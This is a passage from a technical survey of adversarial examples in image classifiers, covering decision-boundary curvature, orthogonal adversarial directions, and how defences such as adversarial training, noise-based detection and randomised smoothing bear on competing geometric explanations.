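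Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, found a similar paradox without relying on flatness. They constructed classification problems where every accurate ReLU network of a fixed size has errors extremely close to some of its data, even though a stable network of another size exists. They traced the instability to a feature that predicts the label well but changes under tiny perturbations, much as Ilyas and colleagues had argued from experiments. These problems may have little in common with photographs, but they show that nearby errors can have causes other than near-linearity.

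### A curved boundary and universal perturbations

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues returned to the perturbations that fool a network on most images. They proposed that these perturbations work because the boundary near many different images bends towards the image along the same few directions.

To see why this would help an adversary, suppose the boundary is part of a sphere of radius R with the image inside it, at distance d from the nearest point. Now walk perpendicular to the shortest path. If the boundary were flat, this walk would never reach it. On the sphere, Pythagoras gives a distance t with t² + (R − d)² = R², so

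t = √(2Rd − d²).

The walk reaches the boundary in both directions, v and −v. If the boundary bends around many images along v, one perturbation can fool the network on all of them, even if their shortest perturbations are unrelated.

This explanation requires the boundary to curve only slightly. The universal perturbations of 2016 that had an l2 length of 2,000 were about 40 times as long as the estimated distance to the nearest error, so t = 40d and R = 800d. A boundary with a radius of curvature of 800d looks flat in a picture drawn at the scale of d, so the explanation is consistent with the nearly straight cross-sections that Fawzi and colleagues had drawn. But flat boundaries with similar normals could also produce universal perturbations, so we can't decide between the two explanations from the perturbations alone.

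The boundary's curvature is difficult to measure, and Paiton and colleagues argue that the published formulas were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius R, where the curvature should be 1/R in every direction. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis was off by several orders of magnitude in many cases. As written, it fails to scale the gradient to length 1 before using it to remove one direction from the calculation. This could be an error in the text rather than in the computation, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have obtained correct values in their own settings.

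They also criticise a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues that does scale the gradient, but that criticism matters less. In every sphere test, the formula's average error is exactly the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, as it would be if the formula gave the correct curvatures plus one extra zero. With 3,072 dimensions, one extra zero would hardly change the average.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

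Paiton and colleagues measured distance and curvature around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They tested ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that caused an error while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. They then repeated the search, each time requiring the new perturbation to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They stopped at fifty perturbations and found that many for all 100 images.

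Their accuracy figures for ResNet-50 can be converted into the share of these images that had an error within a given l2 length along the first, fifth and tenth directions:

| Length of perturbation | Ordinary: 1st | Ordinary: 5th | Ordinary: 10th | Adversarially trained: 1st | Adversarially trained: 5th | Adversarially trained: 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 17% | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
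| 0.25 | 98% | 92% | 89% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 28% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 85% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, the tenth perturbation was less than 2.5 times as long as the first in at least 43 images, since the shortest perturbation found was longer than 0.1 in 54 images and the tenth was no longer than 0.25 in 89. After the tenth direction, the distances kept growing, but ever more slowly. People would start to notice the changes at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one, so the true label probably stays the same for the ordinary network.

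Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary between these directions. For each image, they drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the first m directions and searched along each one. The average distance to the boundary rose smoothly with m. In most cross-sections the boundary ran smoothly from one direction to the next, but in some it was much further from the image in between.

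They concluded that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large, continuous subspaces, and that this contradicts the 2013 idea of isolated adversarial examples. If there were fifty separate pockets, one along each perpendicular direction, the boundary would not usually be at similar distances in random directions between those fifty.

Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, and every distance is again an upper bound. Paiton and colleagues also excluded the many random directions that left the permitted pixel range before reaching the boundary. At least 40% of the random directions remained for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. Since the excluded boundaries are probably further away on average, the reported distances make the boundary look closer than it is.

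The MNIST results are less clear. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than thirty directions. Most digit pixels are fully black or white, which leaves little room between the boundary and the edge of the pixel range. In six-dimensional subspaces for the ordinary network, 90% of random directions left that range before reaching the boundary.

### What a half-space would allow

The fifty directions are also evidence against a literal half-space, though Paiton and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. If all errors near an image filled one half-space, the shortest perturbation would point along the normal and no perpendicular direction would reach the boundary, so the search would end after one direction. A ten-category linear classifier has nine half-spaces, and the search could use each only once, so it would find at most nine directions.

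The 44 orthogonal adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found are compatible with a flat boundary, because their method does not take the boundary's normal as its first direction. Fifty directions from a search that always takes the shortest remaining perturbation are incompatible with a flat boundary if the search is exact, because it would take the normal first, and no direction orthogonal to the normal crosses a flat boundary.

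The pixel range seems to offer a way out. A black pixel cannot become darker, so the shortest permitted perturbation may not point along the normal, which might leave part of the normal for later directions to use. But this does not help. The permitted part of a half-space is still convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose that δ₁ is the shortest perturbation into this region and that a perpendicular perturbation δ₂ also ends in it. The line from δ₁ to δ₂ would then lie inside the region too. A point a small fraction s of the way along it has squared length

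(1 − s)²‖δ₁‖² + s²‖δ₂‖²,

which is less than ‖δ₁‖² when s is small enough. That contradicts the assumption that δ₁ was the shortest. Each wrong category still supplies at most one direction, and nine remains the limit.

An inexact search is a more serious complication. Ignoring the pixel range, suppose the first perturbation is 8% longer than the shortest one. It is then about 22 degrees off the normal, and a perpendicular perturbation about 2.5 times as long can cross the same flat boundary. An error of this size is plausible, because Carlini and colleagues had found that a gradient search overshot by more than that on a small network. But the normal lies in the plane of these two perturbations, so a third perturbation perpendicular to both can't cross that boundary. Nine boundaries would therefore allow only 18 directions, and fifty would require a worse search or much longer perturbations.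 A much worse search is unlikely, because the first distances that Paiton and colleagues found agree with those in earlier work, although that work also relied on gradients and could have overshot too.

The most likely explanation is that the boundary bends. If it curved around an image like the sphere above, a perpendicular direction would meet it at a distance of 2.5d when R is about 3.6d, which is a much sharper bend than universal perturbations require.

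Tests with random directions would average such bends away. If the boundary had a radius of 3.6d in fifty directions and were flat in the other 3,021, a random direction would typically show a radius of about 220d. This could explain why distances in random subspaces closely followed the prediction for a flat boundary while the fifty selected directions did not.

### Curvature at the boundary

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images and the first ten directions for each. At every boundary point they calculated the principal curvatures, which measure how much the boundary bends along each of 3,071 perpendicular directions within it. This requires second derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network, so they trained networks with a smooth activation function instead. The boundary of an ordinary ReLU network is made of flat pieces and bends only where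 they meet.

At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more within the subspaces of nearby errors than within random subspaces, as expected from the averaging argument. It also bent more near adversarial examples than between two test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, most clearly in the subspaces of nearby errors. The larger network gave similar results in a smaller test with ten images.

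For ordinary networks, the boundary near an image bent away from it on average, even within the subspaces of nearby errors. This fits poorly with a boundary that curves around the image like a sphere. A surface that bends away from the image at its nearest point must turn back to meet a perpendicular direction a short distance later. The other nearby errors may therefore lie on parts of the boundary that belong to other wrong categories, or on folds of the same part. Separate categories cannot be the whole explanation, because with nine wrong categories and fifty directions, at least six directions must share a category.

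Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had linked greater curvature to greater vulnerability, and Paiton and colleagues report the same correlation. The correlation in Paiton and colleagues' data comes mainly from comparing two training methods, which change the distance to the boundary and its curvature together, so it does not establish that curvature makes ordinary networks fragile.

### Steepness and curvature

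Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations makes its boundary flatter. This is consistent with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are too linear to resist them, because how steep a score is and how much it bends are separate properties.

Let s be the correct category's lead at an image, and let g be how fast this lead falls, per unit of distance, along the steepest path towards an error. If the score is linear, the boundary is flat and its distance is

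d = s/g.

With a lead of 1 and a slope of 1, the distance to the boundary is 1. Halving the slope doubles the distance to 2. Both classifiers are exactly linear and have errors that fill a half-space, but the second is twice as robust. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the distance unchanged, because the lead and the slope grow together. The distance depends only on the slope relative to the lead.

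Now let the slope itself increase by c for every unit of distance. After a distance r the lead is

s − gr − ½cr².

With s = 1, g = 1 and c = 10, the lead reaches zero at r = 0.36, whereas it would reach zero at r = 1 if only the slope at the image mattered. A defender can therefore move the error further away by reducing the slope or the bending towards the error, and adversarial training can reduce both.

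The c in this formula describes bending along the path to the boundary, whereas Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary itself. That curvature equals the score's second derivative along the boundary divided by the length of the score's gradient, so making the score less steep without changing its second derivatives would make the boundary more curved. For adversarial training to produce both a flatter boundary and a gentler slope relative to the lead, it must reduce the second derivatives proportionally more than the slope.

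In the 2014 formula εmn, the average weight m measures steepness, which linearity alone does not determine. Random networks are nearly linear, and they are fragile because their gradients are long compared with their outputs. Adversarially trained networks can have flatter boundaries than ordinary networks and still have their nearest errors much further away.

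## 2014–2026: what each picture predicts about defences, and what happened

Researchers have proposed many methods for making classifiers harder to fool, including adversarial training. Some of these methods should work well if errors lie in small pockets and badly if errors fill half-spaces, so their success or failure is evidence about the shape of the error set.

The table compares the two pictures' predictions for six defences. Under the pocket picture, small error regions are scattered around each image, in different places for different networks. Under the half-space picture, boundaries are flat and face much the same way in different networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014.

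| Defence | Prediction if errors lie in pockets | Prediction if errors fill half-spaces | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging several models | Large gain, because networks rarely share a pocket | Little gain, because the networks share error directions | Yes |
| Training on random noise | No gain, because noise misses the pockets | A gain too small to stop a typical attack | Hardly |
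| Training on adversarial examples | Fewer errors near training images, little help for new ones | Fewer errors near new images too | Yes |
| Detecting altered images by adding noise | Works even against attackers who know the test | Fails once attackers move further past the boundary | Yes |
| Hiding gradients | Errors stay where they are | Errors stay where they are | No |
| Voting over noisy copies | Large gain, because noise carries copies out of a pocket | No gain from the vote itself | Yes |

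### Averaging several models

Suppose twelve networks classify an image by averaging their scores. If each network has its own pockets, a perturbation that moves the image into one network's pocket leaves the other eleven correct, and their scores outweigh its error.

An average of linear scores is still linear, so the errors still fill half-spaces after averaging, but those half-spaces can be further away. If the twelve gradients had equal lengths and were perpendicular to each other, averaging would divide the gradient's length by √12 without changing the lead, and the nearest error would be about 3.5 times as far away. If the gradients were identical, the distance would not change. The prediction that averaging helps little therefore depends on the gradients pointing in similar directions as well as on the boundaries being flat.

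Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images under gradient-sign perturbations aimed at all twelve networks, with ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% for a single network. When the perturbations were aimed at only one member, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9%.

The attack on one member is the better test. If the gradients were perpendicular, it would reduce the average lead only a twelfth as much as that member's own lead. A step of length 7 would then do about as much damage as a step of length 0.6, while the 2013 search needed an average length of 1.6 on a small MNIST network. The 87.9% error rate implies that the twelve gradients point in largely the same direction. This is strong evidence against pockets whose positions depend on the random seed, but weaker evidence against pockets whose positions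 depend on the data, because all twelve networks learned from the same digits.

### Training on random noise

Random noise almost never lands in a small pocket, so training on noisy images would leave the pockets in place. It would move a flat boundary, but not far. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiments, the noise randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel. This moves an image only about 0.25 towards or away from a flat boundary. To reduce the error rate on noisy images to one in a thousand, training would only need to put the boundary 3.1 × 0.25 = 0.77 away from the image. If the weights follow a bell curve, a gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25 can cross a flat boundary up to about 5.6 away.

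The network trained on this noise misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples. Another, trained on noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, misclassified 90.4%. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that noise often has no effect or even makes an image easier to classify.

Both pictures predict this failure, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Their predictions differ only by a small gain in distance, which an attack this large cannot reveal. The noise-trained networks that Ford and colleagues measured are better evidence, because the networks' nearest errors were about where a flat boundary would put them.

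### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues hoped to remove the pockets by training on adversarial examples. This could correct errors near the training images, but a new image would have its own pockets, and the pocket account gives no reason to expect those to disappear too.

For a linear classifier, the benefit should carry over to new images. The worst perturbation within a max-norm limit of ε reduces the right category's lead by εmn, so the classifier has to learn a larger lead than that. It can do so by relying on pixels that give a large lead for little total weight, which also protects new images. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty on the weights fades once the lead is large enough, whereas the penalty from ordinary weight decay continues. But a linear classifier cannot be constant around every training image and still give different images different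 labels, so they recommended the method only for networks with hidden layers.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a maxout network trained on both ordinary digits and gradient-sign examples that were continually regenerated against the current network. Its error rate on new gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, which is evidence against unrelated pockets around each image. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. A larger version of the network also did slightly better on unaltered test digits, with an average error of 0.78% compared with the original's 0.94%.

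One result suggested that the adversarially trained network was less robust than it appeared. It misclassified 17.9% of digits altered to fool it, but 19.6% of digits altered to fool the original network. Examples made for a network should fool it at least as often as examples made for another, so the single gradient step used to make them was probably missing some errors.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a network trained on single-step attacks classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked ones. The attack uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation, a problem called label leaking. *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) concludes from this and later work that training on single-step attacks does not give strong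 resistance. Training on multi-step attacks gives real resistance, but it needs more computation and larger networks.

The weakness of single-step training is evidence against a strict half-space picture. If a network's scores were exactly linear within the permitted limit, one gradient-sign step would produce the worst perturbation. Networks can evidently learn scores that are nonlinear enough for a single step to miss errors that remain within the limit.

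Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made multi-step training the standard approach. They treated training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss for image x with correct label y. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.

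"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how well PGD finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were far apart and nearly perpendicular to each other. In a linear network, every run would reach the same perturbation. Pixels that hardly affect the loss may explain some of the differences, but some perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, and such perturbations would lower a linear loss.

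Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. This suggests a broad region of high loss with many local peaks, rather than isolated pockets, although points with high loss are not necessarily misclassified.

Mądry and colleagues reported that, under their strongest attacks, accuracy was more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. They also found that robustness required larger networks, and suggested that a robust boundary may need to be more complicated overall. This is compatible with the later finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images, since a boundary can be complicated overall and still fairly flat around each image.

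Researchers now compare such networks on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ranking includes 98 networks for CIFAR-10, where attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the CIFAR-10 networks, and the best classified 70.69% of images correctly under attack. That network dates from 2023, so newer ones may do better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. One with 50 million parameters classified 75.0% of the unaltered images correctly and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

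Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 25 percentage points since 2017, but small perturbations still fool even strong networks on many images. Both the pocket picture and the half-space picture allow errors this close to those images.

### Detecting altered images by adding noise

A detector can make several noisy copies of an image and reject the image if the network's answer changes too much among them. If adversarial images are in pockets smaller than the noise, nearly every noisy copy will leave the pocket. Attackers who know about the test cannot avoid this, because no point in such a pocket is stable under noise.

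If the errors fill a half-space, attackers can defeat added noise just by going further past the boundary. By the earlier formula Φ(−t/σ), only 1% of noisy copies return to the correct side from a depth of t = 2.33σ, which is 0.23 for σ = 0.1. On ImageNet, a limit of 0.1 per pixel value allows a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 39, which leaves plenty of room to go that deep.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, described errors as small "pockets" that noise rarely reaches. They tested a detector that measures how much noise affects a classifier's output, using a ResNet-101 and 1,000 ImageNet images. It separated natural images from adversarial ones perfectly when the attack ignored the detector. They then made the attack reduce the effect of noise as well. After about 100 steps, the adversarial images began to look as stable as natural ones,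 and later they looked more stable. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 20% of natural images, the noise test caught only 6.6% of adversarial images in the worst case, fewer than the 20% expected from rejecting images at random.

Yu and colleagues explained that the adapted attack pushes an image deep into the wrong category's region. This is strong evidence against small pockets, which would have no deep, stable interior. They use "pocket" to describe how rarely adding noise to a natural image produces an error, but their experiment shows that the error region itself is large. The limit of 0.1 allows changes that often visibly distort the image, so the result is weaker evidence about errors very close to the original.

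Another test counts the gradient steps needed to change the image's label. Natural images are only a few steps from a wrong label, while images deep inside a wrong region need more. Together the tests caught at least 49% of adversarial images while wrongly rejecting 20% of natural ones. With two categories and one flat boundary, an attacker could pass both tests by moving the image twice its distance from the boundary, to its mirror point on the other side. The mirror point is as far from the boundary as the original and equally stable under noise. The combined detector's partial success must therefore depend on the thousand categories, curvature of the boundary, or weaknesses in the attack.

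Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used noise to detect adversarial images. They measured how much every other label's score rose relative to the predicted label's score, averaged over many noisy copies of the image. For an adversarial image, the original label tended to gain. Their test detected 99.1% of PGD examples on a CIFAR-10 network, with false alarms on 0.2% of unaltered images, and at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks.

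This success is evidence of curvature. If the scores were linear, noise η would change the difference between two scores by h·η, where h is a fixed gradient. That change would average zero on either side of the boundary, so the test would detect nothing.

Roth and colleagues described the errors as lying in "cone-like" regions. They plotted the original label's average probability in planes spanned by an adversarial direction and a random perpendicular one. Moving from an adversarial image along the random direction raised that probability, whereas a flat boundary perpendicular to the adversarial direction would have left it unchanged. A cone that widens away from the original image fits the later finding that ordinary networks' boundaries bend away from images on average.

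But these cones are not small pockets. The nearest boundary Roth and colleagues found was on average 0.37 from an adversarial image but only 0.27 from a natural one. Adding noise to an adversarial image raised the original label's probability, but never enough to make it the most probable label.

When they attacked the CIFAR-10 network with perturbations designed to work on average over 100 noisy copies of an image, the detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, and the test wrongly flagged 4.5% of unaltered images. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test with an attack designed specifically against it. It is hard to explain how attackers can adapt in this way if all errors are in pockets so small that adding noise moves an image out of them.

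*On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a detector that checks whether a network's gradients stay consistent around an image. The method assumes that the network is locally linear around adversarial images but not around natural ones. If this is right, the half-space picture may describe the region past the boundary better than it describes the area around the original image.

### Hiding gradients

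Some defences process the image so that the gradient is useless or impossible to calculate. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and more elaborate methods, such as rebuilding a picture from small patches. Guo, Rana and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by adversaries who knew the network but not the defence. They credited its strength to randomness and to steps with no usable gradient.

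Hiding a classifier's gradient does not move its errors, whatever their shape, and attackers can work around this defence. Yu and colleagues describe how an attacker calculating the gradient can ignore a step that has none, or average over many random runs. Ford and colleagues found that several defences of this kind also failed to improve accuracy on noisy inputs.

Many other defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past thirteen published defences whose original papers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage under such testing. These failures show how hard it is to test a defence properly, but they are evidence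 for either picture only if we know how the defence was supposed to move or remove the errors.

### Voting over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, a base classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the answer. If adversarial images were in small pockets, noise would move most copies back into the correct region, and the most common label would be correct.

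Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a two-category linear classifier gives the same answers after smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Gaussian noise is symmetrical, so more than half the copies land on the same side of the flat boundary as the original image.

They also proved a guarantee that holds for a base classifier of any shape. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a share p of an image's noisy copies, with p above one half, and an adversary then moves the image from x to x + δ, where δ has length r. We want to know how far the correct share could fall.

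The noise around x + δ has a different density from the noise around x. At any point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

exp((δ·(z − x) − r²/2)/σ²).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies along δ. The correct share falls most when the region labelled correctly consists of the points with the lowest ratio, which are those least far along δ. These points form a half-space. It must contain a share p of the original noise, so its edge is a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

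Moving the image by r brings it that much closer to the edge, and the correct share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For any other shape, the share after the move is at least this large. The vote stays correct while the share is above one half, which holds for every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, suppose the base classifier classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so no perturbation shorter than 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 can change the vote. After a perturbation of length 0.5, at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or 63%, of the copies are still classified correctly. On ImageNet, the noise has a typical length of 97, so the guarantee covers perturbations far shorter than the noise.

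The half-space is the worst case because no other shape lets a single shift turn so many noisy copies into errors, although by the isoperimetric inequality it is the best shape for keeping noisy copies away from errors. If the errors do fill a half-space, any perturbation slightly longer than R along the normal changes the vote, so the guarantee cannot be improved using p and σ alone. For a two-category linear classifier, p equals Φ(d/σ), so R is exactly d.

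Cohen and colleagues gave an example where the guarantee is far too cautious. Suppose the base classifier is wrong only in a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, the image is in the middle of the slab, and the slab contains 49% of the noise. The vote is correct, and no perturbation can change it, because moving the image never increases the slab's share of the noise. But the formula guarantees a radius of only 0.025σ.

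With p = 1 − μ, R equals Ford and colleagues' prediction of the distance to the nearest error, which assumes a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't need that assumption, but it applies only to the vote, so its success does not show that the base classifier's errors fill a half-space.

### Certified accuracy in practice

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet images and tested the votes on 500 images. Certified accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly with a guarantee that covers at least the stated radius.

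| Guaranteed l2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger guarantees but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls. The guarantee is also limited because p must be estimated from a finite number of copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of at most about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, a guarantee of 2.0 is therefore impossible.

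The vote did much better than an undefended network of the same design, but the base classifiers had also been trained on noise, so we cannot tell how much the vote itself contributed. Results collected in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) suggest that noise training is essential. On CIFAR-10, three earlier smoothing methods certified 10% to 13% of images without it, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and 56% to 70% with it. These figures are for an l1 radius of 0.5, where l1 length is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

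If errors filled only rare pockets at every distance from an image, an ordinary network would classify most noisy copies of the image correctly, and voting would work without special training. The poor results without it are therefore evidence against pockets at the scale of the noise. They are weaker evidence about errors very close to the image, because the noisy copies are much further away and unlike anything the network saw in training.

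*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current best methods for certified l2 robustness. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can stretch a small change, so the label is guaranteed when the top class's score leads the others by enough. Smoothing chooses the label by a vote over noisy copies of the input. It works with any base network design, but certification is slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* instead calculates the effect of noise from a linear approximation of the network, and reports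 higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the speed.

The guarantees are still small compared with the perturbations used to test adversarial training. On ImageNet, a guarantee with an l2 radius of 0.5 covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by less than 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of 1/255. Even a radius of 3.0, which Cohen and colleagues could certify for only 12% of images, corresponds to a change of about 2/255 per pixel value, half the limit in the RobustBench tests.
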